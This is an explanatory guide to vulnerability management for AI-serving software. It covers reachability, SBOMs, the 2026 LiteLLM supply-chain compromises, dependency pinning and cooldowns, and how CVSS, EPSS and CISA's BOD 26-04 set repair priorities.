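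The number of advisories for a project depends on how many flaws it has, how hard people have looked for them, and whether the maintainers publish what they learn. All 120 of PraisonAI's advisories list a fixed version. A project with no advisories may have excellent code, or nobody may ever have audited it. Dong and colleagues collected 688 AI infrastructure repositories, but their 251 vulnerabilities came from only 18 projects. It would be surprising if those 18 contained nearly all the flaws.

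The PDF library pypdf had 26 advisories in Safety's count, none of them high or critical. An auditor comparing two packages learns more from how serious the flaws were, how quickly the maintainers fixed them, and whether anyone has audited the code than from the number of advisories.

#### Flaws without a CVE

Of the 1,352 advisories, 167 (about 12%) had no CVE. The share was 20% for AI tools and 10% for everything else. A scanner that looks up flaws only by CVE would miss all 167, even though GitHub had reviewed and published each one.

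Safety has a commercial interest in this finding, but anyone can repeat the count from GitHub's public data. To close this gap without buying a database, the lamp shop should have its scanner check package names and versions against GitHub's advisories or OSV, as well as the CVE list.

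## Inherited dependencies: which flaws reach your deployment

An inherited vulnerability is a flaw in a third-party component that a project uses, directly or through other components. When the lamp shop's scanner checks installed packages against GitHub's advisories or OSV, most of the flaws it reports will be in code that the shop's developers have never read. Some inherited flaws would give a stranger control of the gateway, while others are in functions that the shop's software never calls.

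### How code gets into the stack

A direct dependency is a package that the developers chose by name, such as FastAPI. A transitive dependency is one that another package requires, as FastAPI requires Starlette. Willison reports an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 2,337 packages depending on LiteLLM, so people can run LiteLLM's code without choosing it.

Some code also enters a deployment without appearing in the list of installed packages. An ordinary dependency scan matches only package names and versions, so it covers this code poorly.

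| Route | Example | Does an ordinary scan find a flaw there? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct package | FastAPI in the front end | Yes |
| Transitive package | Starlette, through FastAPI | Yes, if it reads what is installed and not only the developers' own list |
| Library bundled inside a package | FFmpeg inside OpenCV | Usually not |
| Container image | Another copy of Starlette; operating system packages | Only if it opens the image |
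| Copied source code | The pickle-loading code that SGLang adapted from vLLM | No |
| Download during the build | A tool that the build runs and then discards | Rarely |
| Model repository | Python files beside the weights | No |

Even for ordinary packages, the match is approximate. The OSV entry for the Starlette flaw marks every version before 1.0.1 as affected, although X41 found that the flaw began in 0.8.3. That error only causes false alarms about very old copies, but a delay in listing a flaw is more serious. OSV listed LiteLLM's own use of the falsified path separately, as *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), on 29 June, more than five weeks after the Starlette entry. Until then, a scan that checked OSV for LiteLLM's version, but not for the Starlette inside its container, would have missed the problem.

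### SBOMs and VEX statements

An SBOM, or software bill of materials, lists the components in a piece of software. Each entry usually gives the component's name, version and supplier. Many also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two common formats. When a new flaw appears, the shop can search its SBOMs instead of inspecting five servers. If it keeps dated copies, it can also check what it was running on a given date.

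An SBOM lists only the components detected by the tool that produced it. A tool that reads only the developers' dependency file misses whatever the container image adds, and a tool that inspects the image may list OpenCV without the FFmpeg inside it. An auditor can check for such gaps by searching the SBOM for a bundled library known to be present.

A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement records whether a given flaw affects a given product. The status is affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier who chooses "not affected" can give one of five standard reasons:

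- the product doesn't contain the component
- it contains the component but not the flawed code
- it never runs the flawed code
- an attacker can't control the flawed code
- it has a built-in protection that blocks the attack

Scanners can read these statements and hide the matching alerts. A wrong statement hides a real flaw from every customer who relies on it, so the auditor should check the reason as well as the status.

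### Three levels of reachability

Reachability is whether an attacker's input can get to the flawed code in a particular deployment. An auditor can establish it in three steps:

1. The component is installed.
2. The program can call the flawed function with its current settings.
3. An attacker's input can get to that function, past any proxy, firewall or earlier check, in a form that triggers the flaw.

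Suppose the shop still ran vLLM 0.14.0, which an attacker could take over with a malicious video. The faulty video decoder would be installed as part of OpenCV, but the shop's model accepts only images and audio, so nothing would call the decoder and the second condition would fail. If the developers switched to a model that accepts video, the second condition would hold without any change to the code. The third would also hold, because customers choose the links that vLLM downloads.

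The shop would have been exposed all along to the other half of that CVE, the leaked memory address, so the auditor has to judge each part of a CVE separately.

A list of packages is enough for the first step. The second requires searching the code, and the third usually requires testing the running system, because firewalls and proxies don't appear in the program's source.

### Red Hat's assessment of the Starlette flaw

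The Starlette flaw let a malformed Host header falsify the path that some login checks read. Red Hat scores the flaw 6.5 and rates its impact Moderate, because a bypass is possible only if an application bases access decisions on that path. Red Hat rates the impact Low for five of its own products and gives a reason for each.

| Product | Red Hat's reason | A change that would undo it |
|---|---|---|
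| Satellite and Insights services | No login middleware that depends on the path, and every service is behind a reverse proxy | New middleware of that kind, plus a way around the proxy |
| OpenShift Lightspeed | Kubernetes checks callers through FastAPI's dependency injection; the path affects only metrics and response headers | A new access rule that reads the rebuilt path |
| Kubeflow training images | Starlette comes with MLflow, which runs there only as a client | Someone starts a server in the container |
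| odh-automl | Starlette is a transitive dependency and serves no endpoints | A later version uses it to serve one |
| AutoGluon model server | The flawed code is not reachable | Unknown, because Red Hat doesn't explain why |

OpenShift Lightspeed doesn't fit neatly into the three levels. Its code reads the falsifiable path, and an attacker may be able to put a false path into the metrics, but no access decision depends on the result. An auditor who checked only whether an attacker could reach the flaw, and not whether they could exploit it, would have rated this product's risk too high.

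The Satellite verdict is the strongest, because two independent protections would have to fail. Customers can check the training images verdict for themselves by listing the container's open ports. The AutoGluon verdict is the weakest, because the product is a server and customers have to rely on Red Hat's statement that requests can't reach the flawed code.

vLLM is at the other end of the scale. Its key check did depend on the rebuilt path, and NixOS lists the resulting bypass at 9.1, or critical. The severity of this one defect in Starlette therefore ranges from Low to Critical, depending on the software around it. A team that sorted its alerts by Starlette's own score would have treated vLLM and a client that never answers a request as equally urgent.

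### When "unreachable" is wrong

Whether a flaw is reachable depends on settings that can change. The assert flaw in vLLM's activation-function check was unreachable until someone started the server with Python's `-O` option. A company may lose its reverse proxy when it moves to a new hosting provider, and the proxy never protected against an intruder already on the internal network. People are unlikely to reread an old security verdict before making such changes.

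The tools also make mistakes, especially with Python. To determine whether a program can call a flawed function, a tool usually builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which. But Python programs often choose which function to call while they are running, and a tool that doesn't account for this will report reachable code as unreachable. For example, no line in the shop's code calls the function that answers `/chat`; the framework finds it from the request's path. vLLM's `auto_map` flaws were even harder to trace because the name of the code to load was in a configuration file on Hugging Face, so a tool that read only vLLM's source couldn't have identified what would run.

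Automated code searches can miss many real flaws, as Cao and colleagues showed with rewrites and Sun and colleagues showed with tests on MCP servers. Neither study measured the accuracy of verdicts on whether known flaws were reachable, so their error rates don't transfer directly to those verdicts.

These are good reasons not to use an "unreachable" verdict to cancel an upgrade. They count less against postponing one, since a mistake then leaves the flaw open only for a limited time. The auditor should record the condition behind each verdict, such as "no video model" or "proxy rejects malformed Host headers", and add an automatic test that fails when the condition no longer holds. A test request that triggers the flaw proves it is reachable, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

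### Vulnerable and compromised dependencies

A vulnerable dependency contains a mistake that an attacker has to find a way to exploit, while a compromised one contains code that an attacker put there. The installed package may run that code by itself, so the attacker doesn't need to reach it from outside.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found that the malware in that release ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if the program never used LiteLLM. A reachability tool would have rated an unused copy as harmless. By contrast, the malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package that attackers published in May 2026 ran only when a program imported it. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of importing the package.

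Cleaning up a compromised package also differs from fixing a vulnerable one. A newer version usually fixes a vulnerable package, but an operator with a compromised one may need an older version and has to replace every secret the machine could read. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean account of the October incident, warns operators to delete the malicious files before reinstalling. The standard installer, pip, is itself a Python program, so running it would start the malware again.

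A dependency scan can report a compromised release only after somebody has listed it. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, passed on the advisory for an earlier LiteLLM compromise the day after it happened. A scan also examines only what is installed now. Companies often build and test software on machines that exist for a few minutes, so a scan the next day can't find a package that was installed on one. LiteLLM therefore published scripts that search old build logs for the malicious versions. The dated SBOMs would also help.

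### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, to check their software during builds. In March 2026, attackers known as TeamPCP took over the account that published Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, they released a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March and redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of its GitHub add-on. Other projects' build scripts use these tags to select a version of the add-on.

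The poisoned scanner exposed a token for uploading to PyPI. On 24 March someone uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 without going through the project's build system. Version 1.82.7 stole credentials only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code, but installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft. Three days later the same campaign reached telnyx, a telephone-service package. Datadog Security Labs stresses that these were the real packages, not imitations with similar names, so checking the package name carefully would not have helped.

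Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, and Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The download rates are fairly close, at about 1,000 and 800 a minute, so the sources disagree mostly about the length of the window. An operator searching old logs should use the widest window. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check.

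PyPI estimates from the download rate that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, so they fetched the newest version. Hnyk found that 88% of the packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions. Users of the official Docker image were safe because the project had pinned everything in it. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

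### The October 2026 compromise

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a separate repository, began signing its container images and adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named build system that uses short-lived tokens. The project no longer needed a long-lived PyPI token, so attackers could not steal one again.

The October intruder made the new system publish the malware instead. As the gateway cases showed, a key that staff had exposed in May and never cancelled led the intruder to a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. Wang describes what followed:

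- From 10 October, the intruder added workflows (automated build scripts) to internal repositories to collect the secrets available there. These included the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
- The release workflow could build only from the `BerriAI` organisation. The intruder wrote a change that let it build from any organisation.
- GitHub's branch protection rejected the change, because it needed a review and two passing checks. The intruder used the owner's token to override the protection.
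- The intruder pointed the workflow at a copy of LiteLLM in a lookalike organisation, `Berri-AI`.
- One stolen token started the release and another approved it.

Normally, the approval had to come from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers publish, because it wanted to release fixes more often. It was also building every release twice, once for the public and once for enterprise customers who were receiving a secret security fix. The relaxed rule may not have changed the outcome, since an owner's token could have removed the approval requirement anyway.

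In *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, Zanki (2026) found the workflows that collected secrets in LiteLLM's repository. An alert on new workflows that read secrets could have given the company more than a week's warning of the supply chain attack.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| First foothold | Poisoned vulnerability scanner | Exposed key that nobody cancelled |
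| Publication | Direct upload with a stolen token | The project's own release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | From 40 minutes to 2 hours 32 minutes, depending on the source | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | 46,996 to more than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Safe | Malicious for up to two and a half hours |

Park points out that Wiz's October download figure includes copies fetched by mirrors and build caches. The number of infected machines is unknown, and the same caution applies to the March figures.

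The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and the provider keys in LiteLLM's database. It also installed a backdoor that checked for new instructions every hour. In the lamp shop, it would have taken the commercial provider's key.

### Dependency confusion in vLLM's Dockerfile

An attacker can sometimes replace one of a project's packages without breaking into the project. Dependency confusion occurs when an installer looks for a package in more than one place and accepts one with the right name from the wrong place.

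vLLM's Dockerfile, the recipe for building its container image, had this flaw before version 0.22.1. One of the packages it installs came from a private index run by another project, and nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI. The Dockerfile also told the installer to compare both places and take the best version from either. According to NixOS, anyone who registered the name on PyPI could have run code as root during the build and put a backdoor in every resulting image. The flaw scored 8.8. The advisory doesn't mention an actual attack.

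A scan of the finished image might well have missed such a replacement, because the package would have had the expected name and version. An SBOM that recorded where each package came from would have shown the wrong source. Project maintainers can prevent the problem by registering their package names on PyPI, even if they publish elsewhere. Operators who build their own images can tie each package to one index and require a known hash.

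### What a pin holds in place

Developers use the word "pinning" for several arrangements that protect them to very different degrees.

| What the developer pins | What can still change |
|---|---|
| Container tag such as `latest` or `main-stable` | Everything; both tags pointed to malware in October |
| Git tag | Everything, if someone moves the tag, as with Trivy's add-on |
| Package name and version | An attacker with upload rights may add a new file to the same version |
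| Package name, version and hash | Nothing in that file |
| Model revision in vLLM before 0.22.0 | Some of the files that vLLM loads with the model |

Many Python developers use `pip freeze` to record their dependency versions, but PyPI explains that the output isn't a lock file because it contains no hashes. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen upload token could have added a malicious file to a version that had been stable for years. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and knows of no case of anyone exploiting the gap.

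vLLM's pinning flaw was less obvious. An operator can start the server with `--revision` or `--code-revision` to load one reviewed version of a model. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM applied the setting to only some of the model's files. It could still fetch code, image processors, GGUF weights and files in subfolders from the repository's default version, which the publisher can change at any time. The operator would have believed that the server was running the reviewed model. The flaw scored 6.5, and its advisory describes a loss of integrity, not a way in for strangers. The publisher, or someone who had taken over the publisher's account, would have had to change the files.

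If the lamp shop copies a reviewed model folder to a server that can't contact Hugging Face, this flaw can't affect the shop. Blocking the download is more reliable than relying on every loading function to apply a setting.

A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the developer recorded the hash, so a developer who created a lock file during the October attack would have pinned the malware.

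### What a signature would have shown

PyPI supports attestations, signed statements that identify the build system and source behind a package. These would help against an attack like the one in March. If a project always publishes from its own build system, a release without the usual attestation is suspicious, and users can refuse it.

In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. The signature was genuine, and an attestation would most likely have named the real release repository. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and has since moved to keyless signing, which gives each build a short-lived credential and leaves no stored key for an attacker to copy. But this intruder didn't need to copy the key, because the pipeline signed the release.

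Comparing the package with its public source on GitHub would have been more useful, because the source was clean. But Singh found that the package didn't match the code at its own version tag. It matched a later commit, apart from an added folder and five edited files, and four of those edits also appeared in legitimate releases. A strict comparison would therefore have flagged legitimate releases too, and operators tend to ignore checks that raise false alarms. Searching only for Python files in the package that don't exist in the source would probably have found the malware with fewer false alarms.

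### Upgrading now or waiting

The standard advice for a vulnerable package is to upgrade as soon as possible. But operators who upgrade within hours of a release are also the most likely to install a compromised one.

A dependency cooldown makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. William Woodruff, who named the practice, argues that it costs almost nothing and stops most large attacks of this kind, because somebody usually notices them quickly. In 2026, the malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI for less than three hours in March and less than two in October, and telnyx's for 3 hours and 42 minutes, so a one-day cooldown would have blocked all of them. PyPI's example uses three days, and both pip and uv, another Python installer, now support cooldowns. A cooldown doesn't cover container images, so it doesn't protect a server that fetches `latest`.

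Cooldowns depend on someone else finding the malware. Trend Micro writes that people noticed the March attack because a bug in the malware started endless copies of a program and crashed the machine. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for longer than three days. If everyone waited, fewer users would notice a crash. But security companies also examine new packages, and Park credits one, Upwind, with the first report in October. Cooldowns therefore seem likely to keep working against crude or widespread attacks, but to do little against a quiet one.

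Waiting to install a release is risky when it fixes a flaw that attackers are about to use. The LiteLLM project now assumes that attacks begin when a fix is released rather than when the advisory appears. Sysdig's decoy recorded its first attack on LMDeploy within 13 hours of the advisory appearing in GitHub's main database. An operator who applied a three-day cooldown to that fix would have been exposed for most of those three days.

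Two common upgrade tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates, but only when they can identify a release as one. If a project publishes a fix without saying so and issues the advisory later, the tool treats the fix as an ordinary release and waits. The exemption should depend on a reviewed advisory, not on the release notes, because an intruder who controls the release can also write the notes.

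LiteLLM gives customers fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them, so those customers don't have to choose between speed and caution. The company's release engineers spent most of three weeks on the extra builds, which it says it couldn't sustain. It is still considering how to include people who use the free version.

Knowing who can reach a flaw helps an operator decide whether to delay the fix. If a stranger can reach it, waiting is dangerous, and the operator should install the fix at once by exact version and hash, first on a test machine with no real secrets. Sometimes a workaround makes it safer to wait. For LiteLLM's Host header flaw, OSV lists a proxy that validates the header, or restricted network access, as a stopgap. An operator who set up the proxy the same day could then have waited three days before installing the new release. If nobody can reach the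 flaw, the cooldown adds little risk.

In late October, after the compromise, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.106.2 or an earlier explicit version. On 27 October it released 1.106.5, which fixed the enterprise-licence flaw. Enterprise customers without the private fix had to upgrade immediately, even though the release came from a pipeline that had published malware six days earlier. The lamp shop has no enterprise licence, so it could reasonably have waited three days. It still needed the release, which also fixes the file-reading flaw recorded in December, because that record doesn't limit the flaw to enterprise deployments.

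## Deciding what to fix first

A first scan of the lamp shop's servers could report dozens of flaws, and the developers can repair only a few a day. To decide which to fix first, they need to distinguish severity, likelihood and risk. Severity is how much harm a flaw allows if exploited. Likelihood of exploitation is the chance that someone will exploit it. Risk to a deployment is the harm the owner of a particular system should expect, so it also depends on who can reach the system and what it holds.

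Carpenter (2026) writes in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* that teams usually start from the CVSS score and tie their deadlines to it. But that score measures only severity, so a critical flaw that nobody can reach may be less urgent than a moderate one in a gateway open to the internet.

### One flaw, scored twice

In CVSS 3.1, a scorer chooses a value for each of eight properties of a flaw. Four describe the attack: where the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). Three describe the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Scope records whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. Each value has a fixed weight, and if the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

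Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

A loss counts as 0 if the scorer rates it "none", 0.22 if "low" and 0.56 if "high". An easy attack over the network that needs no account and no help from a user has the maximum exploitability, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

The Starlette and vLLM advisories both describe such an attack, because both concern the malformed Host header. MITRE's *Starlette has missing Host header validation that poisons request.url.path* (2026) gives the values for Starlette, and NixOS gives them for vLLM.

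| | Starlette | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | High |
| Impact | 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78) = 2.51 | 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.18 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Score | 6.5 (medium) | 9.1 (critical) |

Starlette's sum is 6.401 before rounding, and CVSS always rounds up, so the score is 6.5.

The whole difference comes from three judgements about loss. vLLM's are debatable, because the bypass lets a stranger use the model but doesn't give them access to everything on the server. If the scorer had rated the confidentiality loss "low", the score would have been 8.2.

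Two flaws can also get the same score for unrelated reasons, so the shop can't use the score to choose between them. vLLM's audio flaw, in which a small file fills the server's memory, scores 6.5, the same as the Starlette flaw. CERT.hr breaks the vLLM score down into 3.6 for impact and 2.8 for exploitability. An attacker needs an account to exploit the vLLM flaw and can only crash the server, whereas the Starlette flaw lets a stranger past a login check.

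CVSS lets users adjust a score to fit their own setup. If the shop's model server accepts connections only from the internal network, the developers can change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent". That lowers exploitability to 2.84 and vLLM's score from 9.1 to 8.1. The NixOS entry has fields for such changes, but they all repeat the original values, as one would expect from a public database that covers everyone's servers.

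### Why a library's score can't include its users' losses

X41 D-Sec scored the Starlette flaw 7.0 under the newer CVSS 4.0. Scores in this version come from looking up the combination of values in a ranked table and adjusting the result slightly, rather than from adding two parts together. CVSS 4.0 also separates losses in the flawed component from losses in other systems. X41 entered no loss in Starlette itself and high losses of confidentiality and integrity in other systems. The firm also recorded that the attack depends on conditions in the deployment, presumably an application that trusts the rebuilt path.

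Those values describe the flaw better than the official ones, but they still produce the same number for every application built on Starlette. As Corgea points out, the harm depends on what the bypassed routes do. Starlette's maintainer can't know what all these applications do, and most of their owners will never write their own advisory.

The user guide for CVSS 3.1 advises scorers to assume a reasonable worst case for a library. For Starlette, that would probably give a score above 9 and make a large number of harmless copies look critical. The official score of 6.5 makes dangerous copies look less serious than they are. Even Red Hat labelled the same score "Critical" in its part of the CVE record, last updated on 30 June, and "Moderate" on its own page. An auditor should therefore look for an advisory on the application itself and, if there isn't one, work out the potential loss from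 what the application can do.

Scores from different versions of CVSS don't belong in one ranking. A LiteLLM flaw that let callers reach MCP tools with an invented token scores 8.2 under version 3 and 8.8 under version 4, according to INCIBE.

### Forecasts and records of exploitation

EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that anyone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate changes daily as new evidence appears. For the Starlette flaw, it was 0.03% on 27 May and 0.35% a week later, according to the tracking site CVE Logic. GCVE's record shows 2.1% on 2 September, the day CISA confirmed that attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

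One attack doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because about two in every hundred flaws with a 2.1% score should be exploited within a month. That score was also higher than those of roughly 80% of all flaws. But a team that waited for a high EPSS score before acting would have acted too late. EPSS is most useful for sorting thousands of flaws about which nothing else is known. It also doesn't account for differences between servers. vLLM's video flaw, with a CVSS score of 9.8, had an EPSS score of about 1.1% in June, and that figure is the same for a public server and one that outsiders can't reach.

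The KEV catalog lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. According to Carpenter, about 1% of CVEs have publicly known exploitation, so a listing is strong evidence that a flaw deserves attention, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, produces a decision instead of a score. The user answers a few questions about a flaw and follows a tree to an action, such as repairing it now or at the next upgrade. CISA publishes its own answers to three of the questions:

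- Exploitation: none known, a public proof of concept, or active
- Automatable: whether attackers can reliably script every step from finding a target to exploiting it
- Technical impact: partial or total

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines "total" as full control over the flawed software, or disclosure of all the information on the system that contains it.

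Only 45.8% of CVEs had SSVC answers when CISA's directive came out in June, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells answers for the rest. Carpenter adds that few commercial scanners could use SSVC data at the time.

### CISA's directive BOD 26-04

On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to repair flaws by deadlines based on SSVC. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced two older directives, under which agencies had about two weeks for almost anything in the KEV catalog or any critical flaw on an internet-facing system. CVSS scores play no part in the new deadlines. An agency needs four answers:

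- Is the vulnerable machine publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers automate the whole attack?
- Do they gain partial or total control?

CISA supplies the last three answers, and the agency has to work out exposure itself. The answers can combine in 16 ways. The table rearranges the rows published by CERT/CC, which maintains SSVC. "Check" means the agency must also examine the machine for signs of a break-in.

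| | Partial, not automatable | Partial, automatable | Total, not automatable | Total, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days + check | 3 days + check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

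This table is worth checking directly because commentators have misread it. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) states that every listed flaw giving total control must be repaired within three days, even if the machine isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated. In that case, the deadline is 14 days. Automox, which sells patching software, makes the opposite mistake. It says that a listed, automatable flaw giving total control gets a later deadline if the machine isn't exposed, but the deadline is still three days.

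Automox also warns against simply counting how many of the four conditions a flaw meets. Counting does work for flaws that meet three or four, which always have to be fixed within three days, but it doesn't work for flaws that meet fewer. A flaw that meets only the KEV listing condition has to be fixed within 14 days, while one that meets only the total control condition can wait for the next upgrade.

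The deadline is set in calendar days and changes if the facts change. For example, an agency usually gets more time if it takes a server off the internet. According to Automox, the period starts when CISA lists the flaw or the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first, and a machine counts as exposed unless the agency can show that it isn't.

Agencies must start following these deadlines by 7 December 2026, according to Securin. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires its providers to follow matching rules by the same date. Private companies such as the lamp shop don't have to follow the directive, but they can borrow from it.

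#### Can anyone meet the deadlines?

CISA tried the method on data from one large agency. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that about 1% of the vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and about 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tenable gives the second figure as over 60%. If other agencies are similar, they can free up resources for the urgent work by postponing most of the rest.

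That condition may well not hold. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Urgent flaws might also make up a larger share of the total at an AI company than at a typical agency, because attackers can exploit many of the flaws in gateways and model servers without an account and can easily script the attacks.

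CISA cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of KEV-listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to finish a repair rose to 43 days. Automox, citing the same report, says that exploiting a vulnerability had become the most common way in, at 31% of breaches. The repair figures could reflect a larger workload as much as slower teams, but either way attackers have weeks to use a published flaw.

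### Five findings, two orders

Suppose the lamp shop has fallen behind on its upgrades, and someone has opened the gateway's port to the internet so that an outside contractor can use it. The developers also keep a container image for training models, which includes an old copy of Starlette but serves no requests. A scan reports five findings.

The automation and control answers below come from CISA. GCVE recorded them for Starlette, and MITRE recorded the others, including those in *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026). The exposure answers are based on network address, so the model server counts as unexposed.

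| Finding | CVSS 3.1 | Place by CVSS | In KEV | Exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline | Place by directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM video flaw, CVE-2026-22778 | 9.8 | 1 | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 4 |
| LiteLLM token flaw, CVE-2026-59822 | 8.2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | Joint 1 |
| Starlette flaw in the gateway, CVE-2026-48710 | 6.5 | Joint 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | Joint 1 |
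| Starlette flaw in the training image, CVE-2026-48710 | 6.5 | Joint 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 |
| vLLM audio flaw, CVE-2026-54233 | 6.5 | Joint 3 | No | No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 5 |

The video flaw falls from first to fourth because CISA had recorded no exploitation of it and the model server has no public address. It is still severe, since a stranger could use a malicious video to take over the server. The lack of a public address is by far the more important reason for the lower ranking, and on an exposed server the deadline would be three days.

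The Starlette flaw in the gateway rises from joint third to joint first because attackers are known to use it and can reach this gateway. LiteLLM's token flaw, which was already near the top, joins it for the same reasons. CISA added both to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*.

The training image contains the same Starlette flaw with the same score. Only its exposure differs, which extends the deadline by eleven days. The image still comes before both vLLM findings because any flaw listed in KEV must be fixed within 14 days.

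The audio flaw drops to last because it has no record of exploitation, it can only crash the server, and CISA judged in June that attackers couldn't reliably automate it, according to MITRE's records. That judgement is surprising, since a short script could upload the file, but CISA may have considered that the attacker first needs an account. If CISA had judged that attackers could automate it, the deadline would move up to 60 days and the audio flaw would tie with the video flaw.

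#### The date in the catalog

CISA's KEV entries for the Starlette flaw and the token flaw both have a due date of 16 September, two weeks after the listing. The table gives three days for the shop's open gateway. The catalog's date probably suits an unexposed machine, because CISA's entry for Starlette leaves each operator to assess exposure. Some entries do have shorter deadlines. According to GajShield, CISA allowed three days to fix a flaw in Cisco's firewall manager that it listed a week later. Anyone who copies the Starlette date into a work ticket may allow eleven days too many for fixing an exposed server.

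Old data can cause the same error. CISA first judged the Starlette flaw not automatable, then changed that judgment on 3 September. SOCRadar, a security company, shows the KEV listing beside the old judgment, so an auditor relying on its page would also give an exposed gateway 14 days. An auditor should take the answers from CISA's own record and note the date.

#### Corrections for this shop

The directive covers one CVE at a time, but attackers combine them. Securin gives an example in which two unlisted flaws could each wait, but together they let an attacker get from a public web server to control of a company's whole network. The lamp shop has a similar problem if its gateway runs a LiteLLM version from 1.74.2 to just before 1.83.7. Those versions contain CVE-2026-42271, a command flaw that attackers can combine with the Starlette bypass. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CISA added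 the command flaw to the KEV catalog in June. On such a gateway, the developers should treat the pair as a single finding that gives an attacker total control, so they should also check for a break-in.

Two other corrections make findings less urgent. The token flaw would expose no tools here, because the shop doesn't connect its MCP servers through the gateway. Nothing in the training image answers requests, and Red Hat rated a similar image Low for the same reason. The shop could reasonably leave that image until its next rebuild if nobody starts a server in it, though a federal agency may not be free to wait.

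The shop repairs findings in groups. Upgrading to current releases of LiteLLM and Starlette fixes both gateway findings, and upgrading to a current release of vLLM fixes both model-server findings. The five findings therefore require three jobs, and each job should take the earliest deadline among the findings it fixes. The audio flaw will then be fixed long before its own deadline, without extra work.

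### Attacks that come before the listing

The main weakness of the method is its reliance on a catalog that can only follow events. The token flaw shows how far behind it can be:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | LiteLLM publishes the fix |
| 7 July | Wiz's decoy servers record an attack |
| 8 July | The CVE appears |
| 9 July | CISA records no known exploitation |
| 2 September | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog |

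The listing came in September, eight weeks after the recorded attack on 7 July. According to MITRE's record, CISA had already judged the flaw automatable in July, so an exposed gateway would have had a 14-day deadline by then. That is much better than waiting for the listing, but still too late for anyone attacked on 7 July.

The table would have worked less well for the Starlette flaw. On 27 May, CISA recorded no exploitation and rated the flaw as not automatable and giving an attacker only partial control. For an exposed machine, those ratings lead to a 60-day deadline for fixing it. On 1 June, Horizon3.ai showed that someone without a key could use the flaw to run commands on a LiteLLM gateway. CISA listed the flaw 99 days after the CVE.

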